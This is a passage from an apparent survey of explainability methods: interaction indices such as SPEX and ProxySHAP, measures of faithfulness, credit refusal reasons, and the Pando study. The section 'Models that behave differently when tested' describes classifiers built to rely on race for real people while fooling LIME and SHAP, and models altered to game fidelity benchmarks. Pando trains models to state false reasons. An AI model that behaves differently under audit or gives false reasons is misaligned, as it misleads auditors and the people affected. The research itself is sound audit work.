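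Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, avoid this by fitting a surrogate with one term for every group of up to ℓ features. A term is added to the surrogate's output only when all its features are kept, and the fit uses KernelSHAP's weights. They proved that Faith-Shap is the only index from such a regression that satisfies the interaction versions of Shapley's four conditions. It gives ordinary Shapley values when ℓ = 1 and recovers the loan formula exactly when ℓ = 2.

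| Scores for the loan applicant | Job | Credit history | Home | Savings | Job and credit history together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | – | 6.5 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 10.5 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

Interaction indices whose scores sum to the same total can still disagree. Tsai and colleagues describe a task that needs at least two of 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair in the group reduces output by 0.1 units through poor cooperation, so all 11 together produce 5.5. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the true values of 1 and −0.1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing. The 5.5 units are then divided among the 55 pairs at +0.1 each, which wrongly suggests that the people in each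 pair help each other.

These indices become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) notes that exact values, like exact Shapley values, require all 2ⁿ masks of n features. Estimating them takes fewer queries, but the usual methods still estimate a value for every group of features. An input with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods could handle only about 20 features.

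### Sparsity depends on the basis

A search can skip most groups if only a few interactions matter. How many matter depends partly on how one writes the function.

The loan formula, 4ab + 2c + 0.5d, is the function's Möbius representation, and it needs only three terms. Each term contributes only when all its features are kept, and its coefficient is the discrete derivative with respect to those features when no others are kept. A surrogate with two of the terms and a constant, 4ab + 2c + 0.25, leaves out only the effect of the savings and reaches an R² of about 0.985 over the 16 masks. The best surrogate without interactions reached 0.75 with all four features.

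The Fourier representation uses the parity of each group instead, that is, whether the number of kept features in it is odd or even. Let A be −1 if the job is kept and +1 if it is removed, and define B, C and D in the same way for the other features. Then

score = 2.25 − A − B − C − 0.25D + AB

The same function now has six coefficients, because 4ab becomes 1 − A − B + AB. A rule that requires five features at once takes one Möbius term but 32 Fourier terms. A rule that depends on whether an odd number of five features is present takes 31 Möbius terms but only two Fourier terms, one of which is a constant.

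One advantage of the Fourier form for a search is that its terms are uncorrelated across masks, so dropping a term reduces the explained variance by exactly the square of its coefficient. The loan score's variance of 4.0625 is the sum of the squares of the five coefficients other than the constant. Dropping AB reduces the explained variance by 1 and lowers R² to 0.75, the fit of the best linear surrogate.

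The other advantage is that noise stays small. A Möbius coefficient for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error about 32 times as large. A Fourier coefficient is an average, in which errors tend to cancel out. Once a method has the Fourier coefficients F, it can convert them:

Möbius coefficient of S = (−2)^|S| · (sum of F(T) over all groups T that contain S)

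This gives −2 × (−1 + 1) = 0 for the job and 4 × 1 = 4 for the job and credit history together.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that few interactions in language models are large. It cites a sparse Möbius transform whose complexity grows as nK log n when K interactions matter. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

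A small percentage of interactions can still be a large number. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) nearly reproduced language models' outputs for all masks using only the top 3% to 5% of interactions. Their main example, a 13-word multiple-choice question, has 16,384 possible interactions of the two kinds they count, so the top 3% is almost 500 interactions.

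### SPEX

SPEX finds the largest Fourier coefficients without listing the groups. It chooses all its masks in advance so that it can recover the coefficients from simple sums of the outputs.

Suppose SPEX queries the loan model with four masks: 0000, 0110, 1011 and 1101. The last mask is the sum of the two before it, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The scores are 0, 2, 2.5 and 4.5. Adding and subtracting these scores gives four results.

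| Calculation | Result | Non-zero coefficients in it |
|---|---|---|
| (0 + 2 + 2.5 + 4.5) / 4 | 2.25 | Constant |
| (0 − 2 + 2.5 − 4.5) / 4 | −1 | B |
| (0 + 2 − 2.5 − 4.5) / 4 | −1.25 | A and D |
| (0 − 2 − 2.5 + 4.5) / 4 | 0 | C and AB, which cancel out |

This mixing of coefficients is called aliasing. In general, SPEX draws a random matrix M of zeros and ones with b rows and queries the 2ᵇ masks that are sums of those rows. Each result U(j) is the sum of all coefficients F(k) with Mk = j, where k is a group of features written as ones and zeros. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient.

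To identify which coefficient a sum contains, SPEX flips features in the masks and queries the model again. When it flips the credit history in all four masks, the scores are 0, 2, 6.5 and 0.5, and the second result becomes (0 − 2 + 6.5 − 0.5) / 4 = +1. The sign has changed, so the coefficient involves the credit history. Flipping any other feature would leave the result at −1.

SPEX flips sets of features taken from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas flipping 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 rounds. At the settings Kang and colleagues used, decoding is sure to work if the features in the group and the misread signs total at most five.

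The last stage, message passing, deals with the sums that contain several coefficients. SPEX uses three random matrices, so coefficients that share a sum under one matrix are often separate under another. Whenever SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it and tries to decode those sums again. For example, if another matrix isolates the coefficient of C, which is −1, subtracting it from the fourth result leaves +1, the coefficient of AB.

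In the main experiments, this took 21,504 queries for inputs of 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992 features. The number of queries grows slowly with the number of features, but it is high even for small inputs, and querying every mask would take fewer queries for inputs of up to 14 features.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or sorting facts in a passage, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles. The next table gives the average R², measured on 10,000 random masks per input, and the number of coefficients SPEX found.

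| Input | SHAP | LIME | SPEX | Coefficients in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 114 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
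| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX improves on single-feature methods by up to 20% on long inputs. For inputs of at least 64 features, its R² was 0.04 to 0.24 higher than that of the best single-feature method. On short inputs, methods that list every interaction did about as well as SPEX, so its advantage there is mainly speed.

One case study used a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. According to the interactions, many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark about not having stretched, pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The deletion tests the explanation on the model itself, so it is better evidence than a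 plausible-looking highlight. But most answers were still wrong, so the sentence was not the main cause.

### SHAP scores and Lasso as surrogates

The negative values for SHAP mean that always predicting the model's average output would have been more accurate than adding up the SHAP scores of the kept features. LIME, which fits its weights with Lasso, scored between 0.29 and 0.83 on the same data. Neither method can represent interactions, so the difference must come from how they choose each feature's single score.

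Forcing KernelSHAP's surrogate to be exact for the full and empty masks lowered its R² in the loan example, and it can even push R² below zero. Suppose that any one of three features is enough for approval, coded as 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, so the surrogate predicts 1/3 for an applicant with only one of the features, although the model approves that applicant. The surrogate's R² over all eight masks is about −0.9, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary linear fit with a free constant. Something similar may happen with long reviews, which often contain many words that support the same verdict. Errors in estimating SHAP scores for thousands of words may also have lowered R².

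Kang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the complete input, not to predict the output for other masks. Shapley values are therefore a poor choice for predicting what the model does when half the text is missing, and Lasso needs no more queries than they do.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are too many for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, therefore fit a cheaper model to the outputs first, and look for interactions in that model:

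1. Draw random masks and query the black box on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which needs no further queries to the black box.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, about 200 in the tests.
5. Refit those coefficients to the original outputs if this improves the predictions on held-out masks.

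Step 3 works upwards from the leaves of each tree. At every split, the method averages the coefficients of the two branches. It also takes half their difference and assigns it to the same groups with the split feature added. For example, a tree might return 4 if the job and the credit history are both kept and 0 otherwise. The lower split, on the credit history, has leaves of 0 and 4 and gives 2 − 2B. The upper split, on the job, combines 0 with 2 − 2B and gives 1 − A − B + AB, the Fourier form of 4ab.

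Trees suit the task if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that the smaller groups inside an important group are also important. To check this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until SPEX's R² exceeded 0.9. They took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and measured the share of the resulting smaller groups whose coefficients were also among the largest. The average share was consistently above 80%.

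Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier basis. In the loan model, A, B and AB all have coefficients of the same size, so the pair looks hierarchical even though the lender gives nothing for a job alone. A rule that needs five words at once would have 32 equally large coefficients, one for each subset of the five, so it would score perfectly on this measure. The high share explains why trees find the interactions, but it does not show that the model uses the smaller groups by themselves.

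Trees fail when there is no such hierarchy. In one simulation, the function was a sum of parities, each over five features. No single feature has any effect on average in such a function, so a tree that adds one split at a time has no useful first split. Boosted trees fitted the function poorly, even though it had only ten coefficients.

For real models, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same R². An input with 100 features took between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries, depending on the setting. ProxySPEX was only about three times faster for a small sentiment classifier and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. With so few queries, SPEX was often no better than Lasso. Lasso's R² soon stopped rising with more queries, while ProxySPEX's R² kept rising and was about 15% to 25% higher on average.

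In another test, the features were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier rather than parts of an input, and the output was how confidently a retrained network classified one test image. ProxySPEX used results from 300,000 networks that earlier researchers had trained on random halves of the data. It found redundant groups, such as near-identical images, and groups whose images helped more together than separately. Only images from the test set's ten classes served as examples, and nobody retrained networks to check the groups it found.

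### ProxySHAP

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the black box. It also discards the smaller coefficients, because a tree with d levels can have up to about 4ᵈ coefficients. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present ProxySHAP, which addresses both problems. They designed it to estimate a chosen index, such as the Shapley interaction index, as accurately as possible.

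ProxySHAP also starts by fitting boosted trees, but it computes the index directly from their leaves. A mask reaches a leaf only if it keeps certain features and removes certain others. The leaf's contribution to a group's score is its value times a weight, which depends only on the numbers of these kept and removed features and how many of them belong to the group. In the tree for 4ab, a mask must keep both features to reach the leaf with the value 4. That leaf's weight for the Shapley interaction index is 1/2 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair, which gives scores of 2, 2 and 4. This calculation is exact and was usually between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast as computing the index from Fourier coefficients.

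To correct for differences between the trees and the black box, ProxySHAP uses the fact that interaction scores add up across functions:

index of the black box = index of the trees + index of the trees' errors

If the trees give the job and credit history an interaction of 3.6 and the trees' errors contain another 0.4, the correct interaction is the sum, 4. The method estimates the 0.4 as a weighted average of the trees' errors on the masks it has already queried. The result would be exact if the method had queried every mask.

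With fewer queries, the correction can make the scores worse. Its variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest groups. nᵏ⁻¹ is 30 for pairs among 30 features and 10,000 for triples among 100 features. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved the scores for pairs with up to 90 features if there were enough queries. It made the scores for triples worse above 30 features, even with many queries. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly below 30 features, or when the number of queries is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

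In a comparison with earlier methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ, which fits all interactions by regression, could have lower error for pairwise interactions when there were around 30 features and many queries.

Two details of the tests favour ProxySHAP. First, for tables with more than 25 features, the models to explain were boosted trees, which a tree-based method can imitate easily. All the tests with more than 1,000 features were of this type. ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks, but with far fewer features. Second, ProxySPEX kept only enough coefficients to cover 95% of the sum of all squared coefficients. When Thies and colleagues raised this limit, its scores moved closer to those of ProxySHAP, so much of its error came from dropping coefficients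 to keep its explanations short.

On CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same number of queries. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving its explanations.

### Reading 200 interactions

A surrogate with 200 terms is sparse compared with the number of possible interactions, but 200 is far more than the four reasons that US regulators consider useful to a refused borrower. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that interactions are hard to read and ask for better visualisations.

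People have trouble even with a few interactions. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that shows how several features combine in one prediction. The participants all had a lot of experience with machine learning and all struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt they understood it. In *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly read a heat map of a single interaction between two features. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a review of the field, calls for more user studies. These results concern particular displays, so a sentence such as "the job counts only together with the credit history" might work better.

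Fourier coefficients are especially hard to interpret. The −1 for the job in the loan model does not mean that having a job lowers the score, or that it has any effect by itself. Converting to Möbius terms makes the loan explanation clearer and shorter, but one Fourier coefficient for five features can become 31 Möbius terms plus a constant.

Long lists may also include interactions that change when the prompt is slightly altered. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers", and compared the important interactions before and after. They counted an interaction as unstable if its sign changed or its size more than doubled or halved. In their case studies, 60% to 80% were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Interactions between many words were the least stable. An explanation can therefore be faithful for one prompt but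 of little use for a nearly identical one.

An explanation that reported only the top five interactions would be easier to read but less faithful to the model. Butler and colleagues found that R² rose steadily with the number of coefficients and levelled off at around 200 coefficients.

Another option is to have a computer search the 200 terms and give the user a short set of features. Butler and colleagues searched the surrogate for the features whose removal would change the output most. These features had a larger effect on the black box than those chosen by Lasso. The loan model shows why. The linear surrogate gives the job, the credit history and the home 2 points each, so it provides no basis for choosing which two to remove. Removing the job and the credit history lowers the score from 6.5 to 2.5, while removing the job and the home lowers it to 0.5. A search of the surrogate with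 interactions would find the second pair, because that surrogate shows that the credit history is worth nothing once the job is gone. The user then has two features to read and can check them with a single query to the lender's model.

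## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Removing two features and querying the model again shows how much the output depends on them. This test doesn't show whether those features would produce the output by themselves, or whether their scores are the right size. Researchers use a different measure for each of these claims, but call nearly all of the measures "fidelity" or "faithfulness".

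### Predicting the model's output

R² over masks tests whether a surrogate predicts the model's output when random groups of features are missing:

R² = 1 − Σ(g(m) − f(m))² / Σ(f(m) − f̄)²

Here g(m) and f(m) are the outputs of the surrogate and the black box for mask m, and f̄ is the black box's mean output. The sums run over all masks or, for large inputs, over a random sample, as in Kang and colleagues' tests of SPEX. A typical random mask removes half of the features, so R² mostly measures how well the surrogate matches the black box on inputs far from the original.

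Infidelity tests whether attribution scores predict how much the output changes when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input x. The product φ·I multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower is better.

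The choice of which changes to test can determine which explanation does best. The table gives the infidelity of three attributions for the loan applicant with all four features.

| Scores for job, credit history, home, savings | Removing one feature at a time | Removing all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2, 0.5 (effect of removing each alone) | 0 | 16 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0.5 (Shapley values) | 2 | 0 |
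| 0, 0, 0, 6.5 (everything credited to savings) | 18 | 0 |

Any scores that add up to 6.5 pass the test in the last column, including the absurd ones in the bottom row. Sarpong and Commey list this test among the faithfulness measures in use and point out that methods with the completeness property pass it automatically.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient minimises it for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values minimise it for random masks with KernelSHAP's weights. A method therefore tends to score best on the changes it was designed for. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because a single missing pixel can usually be guessed from its neighbours.

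They also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation that a small change in the input can cause. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, and neither does agreement between repeated runs. In most of their tests, averaging the explanations of nearby inputs improved both measures.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For selected sets, the standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. With f as the model's probability for the class it originally predicted and R as the selected set, they are

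sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency value means that the selected features nearly reproduce the output by themselves. A high comprehensiveness value means that the output falls sharply without them. The same formulas work for the loan model's score:

| Selected set | Score with only the set kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with the set removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
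|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and credit history | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Job and home | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The job and the credit history do better on sufficiency, while the job and the home do better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the credit history adds 4 points with the job and nothing without it. Someone who wants to know why the applicant got the loan should use sufficiency here, because the pair that does best on comprehensiveness leaves out the credit history, which the approval requires.

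DeYoung and colleagues apply these measures to attributions by taking the highest-scoring words as the set. They average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. On film reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On five of the seven, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, so agreement with people is a poor guide to fidelity. The comparison favours LIME somewhat, since LIME and comprehensiveness both work by deleting words and observing the output.

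### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the model's output changes as we remove features, starting with the most important, and an insertion curve shows how it changes as we restore them in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it. The table uses the average height instead, which ranks the feature orders the same way.

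| Ranking of the loan features | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, credit history, home, savings | 6.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.4 | 0, 0, 4, 6, 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Job, home, savings, credit history | 6.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.9 | 0, 0, 2, 2.5, 6.5 | 2.2 |

The deletion and insertion curves disagree for the same reason that sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. Ranking the credit history last gives a better deletion curve but a worse insertion curve.

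Explanations can also have almost equal scores and still differ. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing only the stop with the highest attribution flipped about half of the networks' decisions. The share of flipped decisions differed by at most 0.02 between the three methods, although they highlighted different families of features.

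A model may also use different internal features to reach the same output when part of the input is missing. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests for this by checking whether an image's insertion score still depends on the features that supported the original prediction. The test requires access to the network's internals.

### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight of these measures in one form:

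faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model's scores s on the two inputs into a result for each comparison ω, and A combines the results into one number. Six of the eight look like this:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Assessment | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
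| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Sum of the group's scores, paired with the drop in output | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected set removed | Drop in output | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features altered, for several set sizes | Drop in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the selected set removed | Output that remains | Single comparison |
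| Insertion curve | Top-ranked features restored, for several set sizes | Output that returns | Mean |

Each choice can affect the result. For example, doubling every attribution score leaves the faithfulness correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite rankings. Their example is a four-feature model in which no feature ever lowers the model's score, so the disagreement doesn't require an unusual model.

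Shanklin and colleagues consider whether measures of faithfulness disagree because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, make different errors in measuring the same quantity, or share an incomplete idea of it. They argue for the last possibility. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true, but a list of features doesn't make clear what is being claimed. For example, "job and credit history" could mean that an approval depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Better measurement can't settle which claim to test, so anyone choosing a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

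This argument also counts against averaging several measures into one faithfulness score, since a high score on one claim could hide failure on the claim that matters to the user.

### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the reasons that a US lender must give for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the law and the official interpretation still require accurate reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select them:

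1. Group related features into factors that can serve as a reason, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse.
4. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that step 4 amounts to choosing the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation:

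Corr(s(x) − s(x with the factors in D reset), share of the named factors that are in D)

D is a random group of factors, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights and reset to the reference values. The bank's procedure therefore implies a fidelity measure, and US law may or may not support its choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of those choices.

The first is the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, partly to show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation also accepts a comparison with people at or just above the passing score. These points support a reference close to the threshold. The bank's procedure allows one, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. With a reference that strong, the notice could list a factor on which the applicant was already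 good enough for approval.

The second choice is how to treat interactions, on which the law gives less guidance. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the short history and the high utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries.

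| Two reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, missed payments | 5 | 7 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 6 above the level for approval. Correcting the two factors in the bank's notice would not be enough to get the application approved, but correcting the short history and the missed payments would. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilisation figure in the credit file were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

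Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss factors that raise the score only together. In the loan model, an applicant who has only a home and savings would not raise their score by getting just a job or just a credit history, so this rule would name neither. Shapley values, with the applicant who has everything as the reference, give the job and the credit history half of the missing 4 points each.

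The official interpretation doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it doesn't specify which rule to use. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting justifies a reference near the threshold but doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Whichever rule a lender uses, it could query its model once per notice to check whether correcting the named factors would have led to approval.

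### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

All of these measures run the model on altered inputs. The output may fall because information was lost or because the model was not trained on such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the second effect can be large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

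Their measure, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses retraining to separate the two causes:

1. Score every pixel in the training and test images with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times.
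4. Compare the result with removing random pixels.

If the method finds informative pixels, removing them should lower accuracy faster than removing random pixels. Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which made that ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy under the same ranking did not fall until the first informative features were removed.

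On three large image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice at every level of removal. Squaring the scores to remove their sign made these methods slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute scores for 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

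These results don't show that gradients give unfaithful explanations of single predictions. As *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out, ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction. The retrained network is also a different model and can use different features. If credit history and savings always occur together, a loan model retrained without credit history can use savings instead. ROAR would then rate credit history as unimportant, although the original model relied on it.

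A retrained network may also learn from the shape of the blanked area, much as L2X's predictor learned from the choice of visible pixels. This would keep accuracy high even after the informative pixels are removed, which might partly explain the poor results for gradients.

### Realistic replacements and training on masks

A remedy that takes less computation is to replace removed features with values more like the model's training data. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes noise separately for each image to keep the altered image as close as possible to that data. On insertion and deletion curves, its masks did better than occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, only after about 20% of the pixels had been inserted or deleted.

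A more realistic replacement can also change what the measure tests. When the replacement values come from similar applicants, as in the earlier example, the credit history's comprehensiveness is only 0.2, because nearly all of those applicants have a credit history.

Developers can also make masked inputs familiar by including them in training. Hase and colleagues proposed adding randomly masked copies of the training examples. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build masking into the training of a language model, Steerling-8B. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

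- **Agreement:** the change in output that the scores predict is within a set tolerance of the actual change.
- **Validity:** the model's training included inputs altered in the same way.

Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden tokens. For each block of text, the training procedure picks a random fraction between 0 and 1 and replaces about that fraction of the tokens with a mask symbol. The model therefore trains on text ranging from nearly complete to nearly blank, and learns to treat the mask symbol as a lack of information at that position.

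Madsen and colleagues explain an output using integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline. The model's training hides each token completely or not at all, so it covers only the two ends of the line from the mask symbol to the real token. They describe the whole line as states the model was trained on, which is incorrect. Replacing a token with the mask symbol and running the model again would avoid the untrained points in between.

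Training the model on masked inputs can provide validity but not agreement. Even if the loan model has been trained with features missing, giving the job and the credit history a score of 4 each still counts their joint 4 points twice. Also, only those who train the model can use this remedy, which rules it out for an outsider auditing a lender.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A dishonest developer can also exploit the use of artificial inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues built a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real people but not for the artificial samples that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then listed harmless features as the most important. They described how the classifier treated the artificial samples, which differed from how it treated real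 people.

Fidelity scores have the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* altered how models responded to incomplete texts without changing their predictions or explanations for complete ones. On film reviews, this raised the average combined score for sufficiency and comprehensiveness from 0.14 to 0.78, out of a maximum of 1. Even randomly chosen words reached 0.77, while LIME's explanations of the unaltered model scored 0.37.

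A good score on masked inputs is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if the developer had a reason to manipulate the score. An auditor is safer comparing the explanation with the model's decisions on real applications, as methods like SLISE do when they fit surrogates to existing records.

### Testing whether explanations help predict decisions

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with new, complete inputs, as in the Anchors paper's experiment with students. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with language models as the evaluators. It compares tools that read a model's internals with asking the model for its reasons.

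Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten named fields, such as the colour and horsepower of a car for sale, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to state their true reasons, a third learned to state false reasons about unrelated fields, and a third learned only to answer.

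GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for those inputs, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows how often these predictions matched the model's answers, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information in addition to the ten answers | No stated reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
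|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave their true reasons, asking them worked best. Otherwise RelP, a gradient-based method, worked best and raised accuracy by about four to five points. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate layers into words, made almost no difference. Circuit tracing, which follows the influence of internal features on each other, lowered accuracy by about two points in two of the three groups.

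The tools were better at finding the right fields than at improving predictions, because predicting also required the evaluator to work out the exact thresholds. Among models that gave no reasons, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised the F1 score by 22.7 points but accuracy by only 3.6. It helped most when the evaluator had little other information. With three example answers instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about ten points for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

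Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 55% of the variation in RelP's scores, but about 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected what the input was about rather than what decided the answer.

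A simple program with no access to the models' internals gained about as much accuracy as gradients, the second-best tool. Its only prior information was that the rules were decision trees, and it predicted by a vote among all the sampled trees that fitted the ten answers. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups.

Pando measures usefulness to a particular evaluator, so a faithful explanation could still score poorly if GPT-5.1 failed to use it. The setting is also artificial, with a small model and short rules about named fields. Zhong and colleagues consider this an easy case and expect tools that fail here to fail on harder ones too. They also let an AI agent try to improve the evaluator for about 25 hours. After 78 experiments, the agent's best version was only one to two points more accurate than RelP.

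## Whether interpretable models built from explanations match the black box

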